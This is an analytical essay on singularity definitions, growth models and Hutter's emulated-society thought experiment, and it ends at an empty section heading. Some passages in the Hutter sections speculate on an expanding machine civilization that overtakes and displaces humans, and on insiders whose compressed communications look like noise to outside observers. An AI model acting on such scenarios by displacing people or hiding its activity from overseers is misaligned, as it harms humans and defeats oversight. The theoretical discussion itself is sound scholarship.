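# Does a technological singularity require superhuman intelligence, or is the appearance of runaway progress enough?

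## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event, or in some accounts a period, in which technology changes so fast or so deeply that human life as we know it cannot continue. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the mid-twentieth century. Science fiction and popular books spread it to a wider public, and people who build artificial intelligence now use the term freely, though not all in the same sense. Some writers mean the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human, while others mean progress too fast for people to follow, whatever kind of mind produces it.

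The choice between those senses determines how many cases are classified. Suppose that engineers no cleverer than today's doubled the pace of invention every ten years for a century. A writer who means greater intelligence would see no singularity, while one who means runaway progress might well see one. Now suppose that a laboratory built a machine more intelligent than any living scientist, but so slow and expensive to run that technology advanced no faster than before. The first writer might well see a singularity, and the second would not. So whether a singularity requires superhuman intelligence or only the appearance of runaway progress depends partly on what the word means, and the word has a short history in a handful of texts.

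Those texts use "superhuman intelligence" and "superintelligence" loosely. Here, "superhuman intelligence" means ability above that of the most capable humans across most intellectual tasks, not merely human ability at a higher speed. "Superintelligence" means ability far beyond that of the most capable humans.

### Four definitions, 1958 to 2005

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turn in human history appears in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam's only mention of the idea is one sentence recalling a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He wrote that this progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, a point past which people's lives could not go on in their present form.

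Superhuman intelligence does not appear in the remark about the singularity. Ulam knew von Neumann's work on computing well, and three pages later he describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata, but he does not connect it to the singularity. The remark follows a different worry, that humanity might one day lose interest in science.

Ulam states the acceleration as a fact and applies the word "appearance" only to the approach of a singularity. He also recalls von Neumann's habit of commenting on history and society in mathematical language, so "essential singularity" may be meant technically. In the theory of complex functions, the term names a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so its behaviour there settles into no trend. That meaning would suit a claim about unpredictability, but a single paraphrased sentence is weak evidence that von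 Neumann intended it.

Seven years later, Good (1965), a statistician, brought machines into the discussion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit this condition.

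Good's argument needs superhuman intelligence to start the process, but speed has no formal part in it. The argument leads to a sequence of ever more capable machines with no set interval between them, so each step could in principle take a month or a century. It also doesn't show that the gains stay large. Improvements can continue forever and still add up to a modest total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 1.

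Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined the ideas of acceleration and greater intelligence and called the result the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) starts from accelerating progress, as Ulam had, but identifies the "precise cause" of the coming change as the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways this could happen. Computers might "wake up", large networks and their users might do so together, interfaces might bind people and computers closely enough to count as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain. He argued that greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

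Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence but disagrees with it. He thought von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If superhuman intelligence were only the cause of the singularity, an equally violent acceleration from some other source would count as well. Calling it the essence rules that out. Vinge (2005) held the same view twelve years later in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where the essential change is the development of creativity and intellect that surpass those of present-day humans. His prediction for a world without a singularity is consistent with this view. If superhuman intelligence never emerged, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, which people would probably remember as a golden age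 and which would also be "an end of progress".

Vinge's notion of superhuman intelligence is broader than the definition above in one respect. He calls a mind of human quality that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity", and illustrates its power with a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Given years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that incidentally set him free. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight, and clearly doubts it. A fast copy of an ordinary person is therefore a borderline case for him, and several of the hardest cases involve such copies.

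The inventor Ray Kurzweil moved the definition back towards speed. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition does not mention superhuman intelligence, but his forecast depends on it. Kurzweil grants that unenhanced humans cannot think fast enough to keep the pace of change rising indefinitely, and answers that the shift from biological to nonbiological intelligence will let the trend continue. He expects people to merge with their machines, and the nonbiological part of their intelligence to be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century.

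Kurzweil also says explicitly that growth rates in his singularity become extreme but stay finite. The changes will only appear to be a break in history, and only to people who have not enhanced themselves. Someone who had merged with the technology would presumably see a steep but continuous climb. Kurzweil's period of rapid change is therefore real for everyone, but whether it looks like a break depends on the observer.

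### Attempts to put the meanings in order

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, complained of "Singularity paste". In an essay for his research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he sorted the people who used it into three schools and gave each school a core claim and a bolder one.

The accelerating-change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let forecasters date inventions in advance. The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky assigns to Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole, which hides whatever lies beyond it. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make a future different in kind, and its strong claim is that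 nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything they will do. Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the intelligence-explosion school, which holds that when technology improves intelligence, the improved minds go on to improve the technology, in a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges up to superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

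Greater intelligence is part of the core claim of the second and third of these but not of the first, which treats AI as only one more threshold on a curve. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that the strong claims contradict each other. For example, a forecaster who extends the present trend in computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has assumed both that such minds are predictable and that they will not speed anything up. Yudkowsky also objected to an older proposal that defined the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, because he found that nothing followed from the definition. The same objection would apply to anyone who called a feeling of acceleration "the singularity" without drawing any conclusion from it.

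Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reviewed definitions of the singularity and the mathematical models behind them in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). His extended abstract on *models of singularity* (2011) lists meanings found in the literature. The first five are accelerating change, technology that improves itself, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, and a prediction horizon. Superhuman intelligence defines the fourth and drives the third. The first two do not require it, since better tools may help people of ordinary ability build better tools. Sandberg writes that either rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence may bring about a prediction horizon, so for anyone who defines the singularity by unpredictability, greater intelligence is only one possible cause.

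The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), distinguishes three senses of the term. In the loose sense, ever more rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which he considers the core of the idea and uses from then on, an intelligence explosion occurs through Good's mechanism, whether or not speed also rises or anything goes to infinity. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity. Superhuman intelligence is part of the definition in the moderate and strict senses but not in the loose one. Chalmers marks two levels of it, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

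Chalmers also distinguishes speed from intelligence more clearly than Vinge had. He holds that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence, so a "speed explosion" and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. His example of a speed explosion comes from an early essay by Yudkowsky. Computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, who are human-level AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years, though the designers never become more intelligent. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, both explosions would happen together. Chalmers says that this combination would truly deserve the name "singularity", but adds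 that physics would stop it at some point.

The most demanding definition comes from the computer scientist Amnon Eden, who edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays for and against the idea. Its introduction, by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), broadly describes a singularity as "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilization. Drawing on that project, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, defined a singularity as acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence. He concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share these three elements. Acceleration means a rising rate of growth in some quantity, which can be intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy through a system. Discontinuity means a turning point after which people can neither understand nor foresee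 events. Eden acknowledges in a footnote that the definition he had earlier published with his colleagues left out superintelligence because readers would take it as implied.

That conclusion depends heavily on the word "careful". Eden traces the modern sense of the term to von Neumann, whose reported remark doesn't mention superintelligence, and at least two of the meanings on Sandberg's list don't either. The formula is better read as a proposal for disciplined use than as a finding about what everyone already meant. Its merit is that it lets us identify which part of the definition a case fails to meet. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, holds two of the three parts Eden counts, since he accepts accelerating change and expects minds beyond ours. He rejects the third because he denies that the arrival of such minds would matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier steps in the growth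 of complexity.

### Curves that reach infinity and curves that do not

Several of these definitions rely on a quantity becoming infinite, or seeming to. Whether a curve can reach infinity in finite time depends on how its growth rate changes with its size.

In exponential growth, a quantity *A* grows in proportion to itself (*dA/dt = kA*), so its doubling time is constant. It grows without limit but is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the quantity grows in proportion to its own square (*dA/dt = kA²*), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes 20 years in total, so the formula reaches infinity in year 20.

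| Year | Exponential: doubles every 10 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite |

For the first ten years, the hyperbolic column is, if anything, slightly behind. An observer in year 5 with noisy data could not tell whether she was in a steady boom or heading for a mathematical singularity.

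The exponential column also shows why a report of "acceleration" is incomplete unless it specifies absolute or percentage growth. The quantity grows by 1 in the first decade and by 2 in the second, so progress speeds up in absolute terms while the percentage growth rate stays the same. Kurzweil's arithmetic depends on the absolute reading. He has the rate of progress doubling every decade and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, which is a huge but finite amount. (His figure credits every decade with the rate reached at its end. Smooth doubling gives nearer fifteen thousand.) He also describes a "knee of the curve", where exponential growth turns from imperceptible to explosive, but an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, and the position of the knee depends on the scale of the vertical axis.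 Somebody who redraws the graph fifty years later will find a new knee close to their own date.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before the date at which it would. Economists and physicists still use that date as a warning that some change of regime must come first. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how one process could pass from exponential to hyperbolic growth. While human engineers improve AI, its ability grows exponentially because theirs is constant. Once AI is as good as the engineers, it takes over their work, and growth becomes hyperbolic because the improver's ability now rises too. As an illustration, the paper assumes that machine ability doubles every eighteen months and that humans start 100 times ahead. The exponential phase lasts almost exactly ten years,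 and the model reaches infinity 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the human lead moves that date by less than five years.

An error about the feedback matters far more. If the growth rate depends only logarithmically on the engineer's intelligence, the curve becomes a double exponential, which outgrows every ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil claims that information technology grows this way. Kendiukhov points out that the current exponential trend is compatible with any of these kinds of feedback, so nobody can tell from the trend alone which one will hold after the handover. But if AI begins to speed up its own development before it matches the engineers, he says, the curve will bend upwards from a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and people could study the new pattern of growth early.

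He uses the same model to distinguish a *weak* singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a *strong* one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The weak kind needs no acceleration, since steady linear growth will eventually pass the human level. Kendiukhov argues that the strong kind entails every other kind, which holds as long as *A* measures intelligence. But he also notes that in models of this family *A* can stand for economic output or for technology, and output could follow a hyperbola for a while, as a population can, with no mind in the system better than a human one. Sandberg found in his survey that even small increasing returns, where an extra unit of input yields more than the last one did, tend to produce radical growth, and the mathematics behind this result does not involve intelligence.

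### Two claims inside "only apparent acceleration"

The rival to the view that a singularity requires superhuman intelligence is often called something like "only apparent acceleration", which conflates two claims with little in common. The first is that progress really speeds up while the minds behind it stay at the human level, perhaps because there are more researchers, better instruments, or the same minds running on faster hardware. In that case, output per year would measurably rise. The second is that progress has not sped up, but observers believe it has. Measured output would then stay flat, and the explanation would lie with the observers or with how the news reaches them. For example, if a newspaper doubles its science pages, its readers will see twice as many inventions a week even if inventors are no busier.

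Vinge himself gives a reason to doubt one of his early symptoms of the singularity, the faster spread of ideas. When he began to write, he could easily think of ideas that would take decades to reach the general culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. He adds that he might just be losing his imagination as he gets older, though he sees the effect in others too. Both explanations fit what he noticed. Telling them apart would require a record of how long ideas took to spread in the 1960s and in the 1990s, which he didn't have.

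Ulam and Kurzweil both write of appearances, but neither supports the claim that the appearance of runaway progress is enough. Ulam describes real acceleration that appears to approach a singularity, and Kurzweil describes real growth that appears to be a rupture. A mere impression of speed is not a singularity under any of the definitions from Ulam's to Eden's, and even Chalmers's loose sense requires technological change to actually become more rapid. The claim that real acceleration is enough without greater intelligence has much more support. Kurzweil's opening definition, Chalmers's loose sense and part of Sandberg's list support it, while Vinge, Good and Eden are against it.

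In any particular case, three questions keep these claims apart.

1. *Has intelligence beyond the human level appeared?* Extra speed alone does not count as a yes, though Vinge's "weak superhumanity" is a reason to record it separately.
2. *Has a measured rate of progress risen?* The answer has to name the quantity, say whether the rise is absolute or in percentage terms, and state the clock. In the speed explosion the designers always need two years of their own time for a doubling, and the acceleration exists only on the calendar. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, goes as far as to define the singularity by an observable quantity.
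3. *Who notices?* It may be the people or machines taking part, those who watch from outside, both, or nobody until a historian looks back. For Good's explosion the answer makes no difference, since the machines would outstrip people whether or not anyone was watching. For Kurzweil's rupture it is most of the matter.

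## A simulated society that runs ever faster

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) defines a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time", without specifying the observer. Hutter was responding to Chalmers, who he thought had not explained what it would mean for intelligence to explode. To explore this, he imagined a society of emulations, computer copies of particular human minds, living in a virtual world like the online game Second Life. The society runs on real-world computers whose power keeps growing. He calls the inhabitants insiders and the biological humans who watch them outsiders. Insiders might notice nothing unusual if their surroundings accelerate along with them, while outsiders might see only a blur. Hutter therefore asks, "If neither insiders nor outsiders experience an intelligence explosion, has one actually happened?"

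Like Chalmers, Hutter distinguishes speed explosions from intelligence explosions, and he reserves "singularity" for the infinite version of each. In this scenario he assumes a speed explosion. Whether an intelligence explosion comes with it, and who could tell, depends on how the society uses its extra computing power.

### The same doublings on two clocks

Chalmers and Hutter both trace the argument for a speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning. But the equations of Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, describe a growing number of machine researchers, not faster ones. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and that a larger community would speed up the halving in proportion. Once machines have roughly human problem-solving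 ability, anyone with money can enlarge the community by buying more of them. Let *c* be the size of the community, with 1 for the human one, *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending. Then

*dc/dt = Rx* and *d(ln x)/dt = Ac*,

where *A* is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, which gives the four-year halving when *c* is 1. Combining the two gives

*dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R*.

The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic, so *c* reaches infinity at a finite date however little is spent. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1), Solomonoff puts that date 4.62 years away. With a tenth of the budget it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.51 years away, less than five times the original wait. Solving the equation again gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.

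Solomonoff thought the middle figure realistic. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year. But he did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that in science such an infinity usually means the equations no longer hold, and he thought the doubtful assumption was the continued fall in computing costs. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, and compared the effect to presenting a century of inventions, from relativity to the laser, in a single year.

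Yudkowsky's version, the speed explosion with a four-year limit that Chalmers borrowed, relies on faster minds instead of more minds. It rests on Moore's law, the trend by which computer chips double in power every eighteen months to two years. In November 1996, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, Yudkowsky measured the two-year doubling in the researchers' *subjective* years instead of calendar years. He wrote that the process needs no increase in "smartness", only "recursive Moore's Law".

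On the insiders' clock, *n* doublings take 2*n* years. On the calendar they take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years.

| Doublings | Speed relative to a human | Insiders' clock | Outsiders' clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 5 | 32 | 10 years | 3.875 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 4 years less 34 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 years | 4 years less 2 minutes |

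The insiders see ordinary exponential growth with no special date ahead of them, while the outsiders see a hyperbola with a limit date. (The four-year limit also assumes that the designers move to new chips only when a doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, the limit would come after about 2.9 years.)

Even the steady doubling would be hard for insiders to see in daily life. If their minds and their desktop computers run on the same chips, a calculation that takes them an hour before an upgrade still takes them an hour afterwards. They could see the progress in the chip designs and in the sky, where the planets would appear to move half as fast after each doubling.

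The economist Robin Hanson objected at once, replying on the list that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the step from calendar years to subjective years needed a more detailed argument (Hanson, 1996). Two years later the list held a longer debate about Vinge's singularity, from which fifteen selected posts survive (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). In that debate Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that processors had become much faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. He added that the doubling time of hardware had not changed in proportion to the number of people working on it, and he doubted that having twice as many researchers next year would halve that time.

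That last point counts directly against Solomonoff, whose second equation ties the rate of improvement to the size of the community. It counts less against Yudkowsky, because some steps in research have to wait for the results of others, and a team that thinks twice as fast can get through that sequence sooner, while a team with twice as many members cannot. Hanson was also working from general knowledge, and asked whether anybody on the list had figures.

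Yudkowsky (1998) offered the argument as an illustration of positive feedback, not a forecast, and granted that nothing justified assuming endless doublings or AIs with the same abilities and doubling time as people. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) set out the assumptions more fully. Yudkowsky guessed that if engineers at the chip maker Intel had sealed computers from ten years in the future, their doubling time might fall from eighteen months to seventeen, because computing speed is not what holds them back. A commenter disagreed, arguing that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old machines. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, Yudkowsky argued, hardware six doublings ahead would multiply their rate of progress in calendar time by 64.

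He also saw why past data cannot settle Hanson's question about subjective years. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so the record of Moore's law fits calendar time and researchers' time equally well. Yudkowsky preferred researchers' time because chips improve through thought and experiment, not through the passage of calendar time itself. This is a reasonable argument about causes, but no measurement yet supports it over the alternative.

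The argument also requires everything the researchers use to speed up with them. Yudkowsky supposed that robots and sensors improve on the same curve as chips, and that investors and customers are emulations too. Suppose instead that each doubling needs two subjective years of thought plus one calendar month of factory work that nobody can speed up. Ten doublings then take about four years and ten months, and there is no longer a limit date, because doublings can never come faster than one a month. Outsiders would still see very fast exponential growth. But after ten doublings, an insider would wait 85 subjective years for each month of factory work, so progress would seem to insiders to have almost stopped.

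Yudkowsky gives a similar example, in which chip research stalls for ten subjective years until somebody makes a hard-won breakthrough. If the stall came after ten doublings, it would last about three and a half days on the calendar, so outsiders might not notice what insiders experienced as a decade of stagnation.

Hutter accepts that physical limits will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. He replies that today's computers are so far from those limits that a planet converted into the best possible computers, which he calls "computronium", would still be a reasonable approximation to one. That may be true, but his own definition requires infinite change, which no finite change can meet. If an approximation is enough, someone has to judge how large a finite change must be to count.

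### What the extra computing power buys

If computing power stays fixed, Hutter expects a society much like ours, whose members would invent things, make art and follow fashions. They could copy objects at will but could not build faster virtual computers. He allows for sudden transitions and collapses, but finds an intelligence explosion implausible even if the inhabitants improve their algorithms. He gives little argument for this claim, and it may be too strong. An emulation reproduces a brain in detail, which is probably an inefficient way to produce thought, so better software might free up a great deal of computing power on the same machines. Fixed hardware would still limit intelligence, but nobody knows how far above the human level that limit lies.

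If computing power grows and the operators use it to speed up everything in the virtual world, both the people and their surroundings, the inhabitants could not tell. They would still have as many thoughts while a virtual kettle boiled. If they had a window onto the real world, they would see it slow down. With hyperbolic growth, an endless future for them would fit into a finite stretch of our time, and they would see the universe outside come to a halt. Hutter notes that this is the reverse of watching an astronaut fall into a black hole. He adds that outsiders would seem slower to the insiders, but not less intelligent.

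The insiders would not be any cleverer either. An outsider who played back a recording in slow motion would find ordinary people having ordinary thoughts. So the answer to Hutter's question, for a uniform speed-up, is that no intelligence explosion happened, because nobody became more intelligent. Whether anyone noticed makes no difference. A speed explosion did happen, and both sides can measure it through the window by counting insider thoughts per turn of the Earth, which gives the same number whoever counts. If somebody closes the window, only the outsiders still have evidence of the speed-up.

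The operators might instead use the extra power to add inhabitants, which is close to Solomonoff's model. Each individual then has the same computing power as before, and Hutter concludes that individual intelligence stays bounded. A larger society could still produce more inventions per year and, taken as a single organism, might even undergo an intelligence explosion. Hutter is unsure about this. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but it isn't clear that the effect keeps growing with size, and larger groups do not reliably make better decisions. Solomonoff was more hopeful about one large machine than about a crowd. He observed in an afterthought that scientists have to put their ideas into words to share them, while the parts of a single machine could exchange everything in full detail, so its productivity should grow by much more than its capacity.

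Damien Sullivan, a participant in the 1998 debate, argued that human organizations already accomplish superhuman things, such as building the Boeing 747, which no single person fully understands. In that sense, he wrote, the singularity has already happened, and its causes were language, money, writing and law. Groups can indeed achieve what no member could, but a company that builds aircraft cannot do most of what one person's mind can do, so it falls well short of Good's machine, which surpasses people in every intellectual activity.

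Unlike speeding up the inhabitants, adding more of them leaves insiders and outsiders experiencing time at the same rate, so both see more inventions each year. An ordinary mind inside the crowded world could feel as overwhelmed as any human outside it. If larger communities do invent faster, which Hanson's objection puts in doubt, this is the clearest of Hutter's cases in which progress accelerates measurably, everybody can see it, and no individual mind rises above the human level. It would be a singularity in Chalmers's loose sense if the consequences were unpredictable. It would be one in Vinge's sense only if the society as a whole had become a superhuman mind.

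Hutter also considers speeding up only a mind, which he calls an agent, or only its environment. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for every action it takes. He compares this to having slow colleagues who suddenly start answering promptly. The agent's decisions become better informed but less carefully reasoned, and even with instant access to all information, it could use only as much as it could process. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between events but less new information for each thought. Its decisions should improve, up to the limit of what can be inferred from that information.

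An emulation that deals only with others running at its own speed gains no advantage over them. If it traded on a human stock exchange and ran a thousand times faster than the human traders, it would have about 17 minutes to consider each second of trading, and its rivals might well call it brilliant. It would also notice its advantage, because the market would seem very slow. So the same increase in speed can look like greater intelligence or go unnoticed, depending on whether the mind's surroundings speed up too.

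### What outsiders could see

Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. He thinks both are already under way, since people are building faster computers and more of them.

In an inward explosion, outsiders could at first record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. After ten doublings, a single day's recording would take nearly three years to play at human speed. Later, their recording equipment would become too slow too. Insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information. Outsiders could extend their brains artificially, but the extensions would eventually make up most of the brain, gradually turning its owner into an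 insider. Hutter expects intelligent contact to end after a brief period. Outsiders could still measure heat and other coarse physical properties, but he doubts that they would connect these with intelligence.

That doubt seems excessive, at least for the first generations. The people who started the emulations would remember doing so, and they would notice the growing demand for electricity. Hutter's picture would be more believable after a few centuries, once people had forgotten.

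An outward explosion would threaten the outsiders, who would soon be competing for resources with a more capable civilization. They might flee, but Hutter expects the expansion, moving at up to the speed of light, to overtake them eventually. The speed of light also rules out runaway growth over the long run. Bostrom notes in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that the space a civilization occupies can therefore grow no faster than the cube of time, and that physics limits how much information a given volume can hold. Cubic growth eventually falls behind exponential growth because each doubling takes longer than the one before. An outward explosion could therefore destroy all the outsiders without being a singularity by Hutter's definition.

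Hutter adds an argument from information theory for why an advanced virtual society might look meaningless to outsiders. Its members would have good reason to compress their data, both to save memory and to find regularities. A maximally compressed message has no regularities left, so nobody without the key could tell it from random noise. Too much information can also amount to none, because a library of all possible books has zero information content. He tentatively concludes that a society of growing intelligence will become harder and harder for outsiders to tell from noise.

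The mathematics is sound, but it applies to data and not to everything a society does. Computers usually must unpack compressed data before working on it. No program can find the shortest description of every piece of data, so real compression tends to leave some pattern behind. Anyone sending messages over an unreliable channel also adds redundancy to protect them from errors. The insiders must also send designs to real factories in a form that machines there can follow. The comparison with the library is even weaker. A complete library contains no information because nobody has selected any of the books, whereas people in a working society select all the time.

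More importantly for Hutter's question, noise is not evidence of intelligence. A well-compressed file from an ordinary office looks random to somebody who intercepts it. A fast society of human-level minds with good compression could look just as random as a society of superintelligent ones, so an outsider couldn't tell them apart. Outsiders might miss an intelligence explosion because it looks like noise, but seeing noise gives them no reason to believe that one is taking place.

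Hanson disagreed with Hutter about how abruptly outsiders would stop understanding the insiders. *Hutter on Singularity* compares the outsiders to foragers living alongside farming societies, and to farmers living outside industrial cities. In both cases change was faster on the inside, and the faster it became, the harder it was for outsiders to understand, but there was no sharp boundary where understanding became "impossible". Hal Finney had made a related point in the earlier debate. Butterflies understand nothing about us, but they treat people as large animals to avoid, and their predictions work well at that level of detail. Outsiders might have a similarly crude but useful picture of the insiders.

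In Hanson's history, people all thought at about the same speed, and a farmer could move to the city and had years to learn its ways. The speed explosion has no sharp boundary either, since a twofold difference in speed is a nuisance, a thousandfold one makes conversation nearly hopeless, and there is every stage in between. But the later stages pass very quickly. The ratio takes almost four years to reach a thousand and then climbs to a million in about 34 hours. Hanson may be right that comprehension fades gradually, but an outsider who slept through the last night would still experience a sudden break. The break would be less sudden if the chip factories could not keep up with the designers, because outsiders would have more time.

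Hanson also questioned whether outsiders would have to flee. Farmers took over usable land quickly by the standards of their own growth, but industry has left farming in place for many industrial doubling times because industry needs much less land. He asked why a faster economy would quickly displace old uses of land if land is not central to it. One reader replied that if the number of AIs doubled every year, there would be about 100,000 AIs for every human fifty years after the first one, and they would want the Earth's surface for cooling. The arithmetic is correct, and Hanson's argument does depend on the new economy needing little land. Farms and factories can share a continent as long as factories are few, but a civilization of computers needs somewhere to collect energy and get rid of heat.

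### Whether speed counts as intelligence

Chalmers claims that speed and intelligence explosions are logically independent, so either could occur without the other. Hutter's uniform speed-up is an example of speed without greater intelligence, while Good's sequence of machines, at a steady ten years per design, would gain intelligence without speeding up. A speed explosion could also come with limited gains in intelligence. Suppose the intervals between generations halve, as in the speed explosion, but the gains halve too, with the second generation adding 10% of the first one's intelligence, the third adding 5%, and so on. Four calendar years then contain infinitely many generations, but none is even 20% more intelligent than the first. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised shrinking gains as an objection to the intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that his definitions already excluded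 this problem because they required each generation to gain at least some fixed minimum. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether real machines would achieve that minimum.

The independence rests on the assumption that speed alone adds no intelligence, which Chalmers states but does not argue for. This assumption fits awkwardly with how he measures intelligence. To avoid disputes about machine consciousness, he measures it wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces. But a faster mind behaves differently, because it solves within an hour problems that a slower copy would still be working on. To keep speed out of the measure, Chalmers has to compare what systems can eventually produce and ignore when they produce it. This is a sensible way to compare mathematicians, but a strange way to compare drivers, who have to react in time.

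Bostrom, by contrast, counts speed as one form of superintelligence. Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* describes a "speed superintelligence" as an AI that functions like a human mind but much faster. At a millionfold speed-up, a subjective year passes in about 30 seconds. Bostrom's usage is suited to judging what a system could do to the rest of the world, since a rival that can do a year's thinking every half minute would be formidable whatever its IQ. On that usage, Hutter's uniformly accelerated society becomes superintelligent even though its members have no better ideas than they could have had before.

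Vinge's "weak superhumanity" lies between these positions. In the 1998 debate he said that if faster emulations were all we had, the participants "would not become much greater within themselves", and that even immortality would leave them limited by the original blueprint. To the outside world, however, "a form of superhumanity would exist". For Vinge, then, a sped-up mind can be superhuman to an outside observer but ordinary to itself. This explains the stock-market example better than saying that speed always counts or never does. But if weak superhumanity is enough for a singularity, then whether one has occurred depends on how fast the observer's own brain runs, and Vinge's requirement of superhuman intelligence becomes partly a requirement about appearances.

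Hutter agrees with Chalmers that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't think speed and intelligence can be cleanly separated. He asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that gives the same answers more slowly. More computing power can also make some programs more capable and others merely quicker. A chess program that looks further ahead in the time allowed will find moves it would otherwise have missed, while one that recites stored moves will only recite them sooner. Yudkowsky thought that merely faster minds left out the interesting part of an intelligence explosion. In his comparison, a chimpanzee given a hundred years could not do what a human does in ninety-five.

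If the insiders did become more intelligent, they might not notice a break in history. Another participant in the debate, Michael Lorrey, argued that people who improve along with their technology always regard themselves as normal, so they see the singularity as a horizon they never reach. Vinge agreed that somebody who became greater than human would be right to see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as that from chimpanzee to human, though he thought augmented participants "might take it in stride".

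In the remaining version of Hutter's case, intelligence really rises while the insiders feel normal and the outsiders see noise. Hutter accepts that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. That is hard to reconcile with defining a "singularity" by observable quantities, unless "observable" means that somebody with the right instruments could have measured the change. It would then be enough that the insiders could have tested themselves before and after, even if they never did.

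A speed explosion would probably lead to greater intelligence before long. Yudkowsky thought it certain that somebody would try to modify the emulations to make them more intelligent, and that the modified ones would then modify themselves further. Hutter reaches a similar conclusion by considering how inhabitants compete for computing power. Those who are good at acquiring and using it spread, and he expects this pressure to raise the intelligence of individuals if each inhabitant's share keeps growing. He adds that it is unclear whether the result would count as an explosion.

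## Real changes that nobody notices at the time

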